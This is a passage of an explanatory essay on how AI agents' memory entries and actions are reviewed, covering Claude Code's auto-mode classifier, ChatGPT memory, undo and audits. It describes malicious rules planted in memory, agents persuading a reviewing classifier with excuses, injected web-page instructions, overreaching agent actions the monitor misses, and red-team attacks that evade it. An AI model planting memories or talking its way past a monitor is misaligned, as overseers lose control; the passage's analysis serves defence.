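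If 16 of Marta's 20 daily proposals are notes, sorting leaves her four to read, which takes three minutes. If 10% of the notes are wrong, the agent saves an average of 1.6 wrong notes a day without her reading them. This may be acceptable for notes about fonts, but an agent that searches its notes can act on a wrong one, and a later reflection pass can use it as evidence for a rule.

Sorting fails more seriously when it labels a rule as a note. "User does not take appointments before 10:00" is worded as a description of Marta, but her agent follows it as an order. An attacker can word a malicious rule the same way, as with the planted preference for booking hotels through a particular firm. Marta's agent drafts about 120 proposals a month that would change its behaviour. If the sorter labels one in 20 of these as notes, six a month skip review. Their wording will tend to hide their effect,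 so she is also unlikely to notice them later.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested a related kind of sorting, in which a classifier decides which permissions an agent needs for a task. RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model than Claude Haiku, withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Haiku did so in 11%, but it could also leave the agent with more permissions than it needed, so the developer had to choose which mistake to make more often. RoBERTa-large could let up to 84% of tasks go ahead automatically, with less leftover risk than Haiku at the same rate. Only Haiku could reach higher rates, between 86% and 90%.

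The mistakes were also concentrated. Permission to read a database accounted for 34% of the excess risk, partly because the study gave triple weight to unnecessary grants of that permission. A memory sorter could similarly make many mistakes on one kind of entry, such as appointments, and its average accuracy wouldn't reveal this.

The study recommends that classifiers lean towards denying high-risk permissions and allowing low-risk ones. For memory, this would mean sending Marta any entry the sorter is unsure about. The program could also sort entries by how they will be used instead of how they are worded, and hold for her review any entry the agent will consult when it replies to other people. Similarly, an engineer named Kai in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets an automatic reviewer handle all the code he writes. But he approves each step himself when Claude reviews a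 pull request on his behalf, because that affects other teams.

A program can also show the user who a change will affect. When Copilot asks to save a memory, the prompt shows whether it will be a personal preference or a fact visible to everyone who contributes to the project, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026). This helps people decide which prompts to read carefully, though it doesn't reduce the number of prompts.

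### A second model as reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode hands approval to a second model, the classifier. Most actions never reach the classifier because Claude Code already allows those that can't change anything, such as searching files, and most edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier.

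The classifier first gives a yes-or-no answer without any reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it looks at the same material again and reasons before it decides. Because most actions pass the fast check, the slow one runs only occasionally. Anthropic measured the effect on three sets of actions:

| What Anthropic measured | Fast check only | Both checks |
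|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions by employees) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If nearly all the employees' actions were harmless, the slower second check reduced false alarms from about 850 to about 40. It also let more bad actions through. This follows from the design, because the second check receives only the actions that the fast check flagged. It can wrongly clear some of those, and it has no chance to catch bad actions that the fast check allowed.

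The 17% miss rate is only about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. But Claude had really tried to take these actions, so they are more informative about everyday mistakes than the thousand invented leaks.

Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and Claude's actions, but removes Claude's messages and tool results. Otherwise, Claude might persuade the classifier with an excuse, such as that the user had implicitly agreed earlier, or a web page might include instructions that the classifier follows. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on overreaching actions when it could see Claude's messages and tool results. When it saw only Claude's actions, it missed the fewest bad ones but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

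When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A false alarm therefore usually makes the agent try once more instead of interrupting the user.

### Comparing sessions without random assignment

Anthropic examined flagged Claude Code sessions from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and 7 or more counted as serious. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live company database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. The gap remained at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

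Anthropic did not assign users to the two modes at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways that affect harm. For example, someone who works on a live payment system has good reason to approve each action by hand, and Anthropic recommends reviewing high-stakes changes personally. Mistakes there would also do more damage in either mode.

The comparison also depends on which sessions the safety systems flagged. For example, each mode could have 10,000 sessions, 20 of them with serious harm. If the systems flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 auto sessions, including all the harmful ones, serious harm would appear in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto sessions, even though the modes were equally safe. These totals are invented, and Anthropic doesn't publish the real ones. To separate the effect of auto mode from the differences between its users, Anthropic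 would have to assign the mode at random and count the harm in all sessions.

On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. It said the data in its article applied specifically to Claude Code, so people who use the other apps for letters and travel will have a reviewer whose published error rates come mainly from programming.

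### Whether a model can judge a fact about Marta

A second model can recognise some dangerous actions without knowing much about the user, such as sending passwords to an unknown website, which is a bad idea for almost everyone. But the reviewer needs evidence to check a statement about Marta, because a false one looks exactly like a true one.

A model with access to Marta's messages could compare each proposal with what she wrote. It might flag that the entry about her night shifts leaves out "this week", and it wouldn't get tired after 50 proposals. But it couldn't detect that she ordered the vegetarian meal for a colleague, or that Priya had left, if she never mentioned either, so only Marta can say whether the log gives the right impression of her.

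Removing the agent's explanations would help with memory too. An agent that has misread Marta will probably justify its mistake confidently, and a reviewer that read the explanation might accept it. But removing tool results would hide evidence the reviewer needs. For instance, the agent got the date and price of her boiler repair from an email. Anthropic acknowledges a similar drawback in auto mode, where the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked up "job abc123" or made it up if the user never mentioned it. A memory reviewer could receive short quotations with their sources, though these might reintroduce hostile instructions.

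A wrong memory can also mislead the reviewer. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, auto mode's classifier reads the user's CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Claude. If a false rule got into that file, both the agent and the classifier could follow it. Claude Code has safeguards for its configuration folder but exempts the Markdown files where Claude keeps its automatic memory.

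A second model is more useful for filtering proposed memory entries than for giving them final approval. It could reject entries that the log doesn't support and mark those that go beyond it. If it could also approve the rest on its own, it would admit every false entry that had good evidence, including "Decline morning appointments without asking", which a dozen real bookings seemed to support.

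### Automatic writing in ChatGPT

OpenAI has users correct memories after ChatGPT saves them. When OpenAI introduced memory in April 2024, ChatGPT saved facts during conversations, mostly when users asked it to. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) explains that these memories tended to become outdated. In April 2025 the company added a background process that draws on past chats. It calls this process dreaming, as OpenClaw does, and began releasing a much more capable version in June 2026.

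The new version continually rewrites what ChatGPT knows about the user. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Approving an entry once can't keep it current in this way. The process might have lifted the restriction in Marta's message the following Monday if it had kept the words "this week", but it would have had no date to act on if it had dropped them in the first draft.

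OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT's answers used what it should have remembered. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* gives the scores, which are missing from the text of OpenAI's announcement. ChatGPT recalled facts correctly in 82.8% of tests, up from 67.9% in 2025. It followed preferences in 71.3%, up from 31.4% for the 2024 system, and accounted for the passage of time in 75.1%, up from 52.2% in 2025. The scores measure answers, so they don't show how many stored statements were false or how many of the false ones users corrected.

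Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers and correct it by typing a note or highlighting a passage. Reading a page of prose once a month would be much less work for Marta than reviewing 600 proposals. But OpenAI says on its help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, that the summary may leave out details that are less relevant or unsuitable for it, so Marta could read it all without finding the rule about ten o'clock.

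An answer may come with a list of sources below it, where the user can open the chat, file or email behind the answer and mark it as not relevant. This lets the user make the correction where the memory affected the answer, although the list may be incomplete. It helps only if the user sees the answer. If an agent turned down a clinic on the user's behalf, for example, the reply would go to the clinic and not to the user.

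The controls need careful wording because using one may not remove a fact completely. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a fact but doesn't delete its source. Deleting a saved memory doesn't delete the chat it came from, or vice versa. To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete it from the memory, the chats, any files and any connected apps. If Marta turned memory off and later on again, ChatGPT could derive the same false fact from the remaining chats.

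### Version history, trial periods and undo

Undo works best when the program keeps old versions. Anthropic logs every change to memory in Claude Managed Agents. According to *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, developers can see which agent and session a memory came from and return to an earlier version. They can also redact old versions. Without redaction, if Marta deleted the door code to her mother's flat, the version history would still contain it. ChatGPT offers version history for saved memories on some plans.

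Going back to an earlier version of the whole memory also discards every good entry saved since. It is usually better to replace the faulty entry, mark it as superseded and link it to its correction. The link tells the next reflection pass that Marta has already rejected the old wording. It can also lead to anything built on the mistake. After she corrected her agent in May, its records might look like this:

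| Item | New status |
|---|---|
| March: "User does not take appointments before 10:00" | Superseded by "User does not take appointments before 10:00 in weeks when she works nights" |
| April: "Decline morning appointments without asking" | Suspended until Marta decides, because the bookings behind it followed the March entry |
| May: declined the clinic's offer at 8:30 | Shown to Marta; she will have to phone the clinic |

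The program can build such a table only if it has recorded which entries were in the prompt each time the agent acted, as Wang and colleagues do in their analysis.

As the last row shows, undo can't reverse everything. The agent's program controls the file that holds its memory, so it can restore an entry's old text exactly. If no session has used the new entry yet, this removes its effect completely. But restoring an entry doesn't reverse what the agent has already done because of it, as with Marta's clinic appointment. The program also can't undo a message that is already in somebody else's inbox, and it can't reverse a payment unless the other party returns the money.

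A trial period limits how long an unreviewed entry can do harm. When GitHub opened Copilot's memory to the public in January 2026, it said that memories would expire after 28 days (GitHub, 2026). An agent that checks a memory against the code and finds it useful can save it again, which restarts the 28-day period. Two months later, GitHub turned the feature on by default for individual subscribers, and repository owners could review and delete memories after they were saved (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026).

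For personal facts, renewal has the same weakness as OpenClaw's scores, because both favor entries that get used. The trial should end with a question to the user instead. By then Marta would have had four weeks to notice a problem, although the night-shift entry caused none that she could see.

### Measuring what reviewers miss

Each of these methods needs an occasional check, because the errors that users notice are not a fair sample. In an audit, the program would show Marta a few entries chosen at random and ask her to compare them with the log. It should draw from the notes it saved without asking as well as from the proposals she approved. It should also include some drafts that the filters discarded, since good proposals discarded by mistake don't appear in memory. To look for facts that never became proposals, it could pick passages from the log and ask her whether they contain anything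 worth keeping.

Small audits give only rough estimates. If Marta finds two wrong entries among 50, the best estimate is that 4% are wrong, but the true share could plausibly be between 1% and 13%. An audit of this size would still reveal a sorter that was failing badly.

Audits only measure what is in memory, so to measure how well Marta reads, the program has to plant deliberately wrong proposals. It could take a fact she has confirmed, change a name or remove a condition, mix the result with her real proposals, and record whether she rejects it. If she approves it, the program must discard it and tell her. Planted proposals should not involve medicines or money, in case she remembers the false version.

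The number required comes from a standard formula. To estimate a catch rate near p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, the program needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

planted proposals. With p = 0.5 and m = 0.1, n is about 96. At one a day, this would take more than three months, during which Marta's habits could change. Ten planted proposals would give only a hint. If she caught all ten, her true catch rate could still be as low as 74%. A developer could plant one proposal each for 96 users and have an answer in a day, but it would describe the average user and might not apply to Marta.

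The planted mistakes must also resemble real ones. Marta will catch "Marta's manager is Paul" more often than an entry that lacks "this week", so a test made of wrong names would overstate how many real errors she catches. It would be better to base the planted mistakes on errors found in the audits. If she knows that some proposals are deliberately false, she may also read more carefully, and the measured rate may hold only while the planting continues. The program should also record how often she rejects proposals known to be correct, to detect whether she simply rejects a lot.

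An automatic reviewer needs the same kind of test, with cases that its developers haven't seen. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic the ones that got past auto mode. After Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo tested it on a second set that it had kept back. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the old one would have missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one would have caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against applying that figure to ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to be more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.
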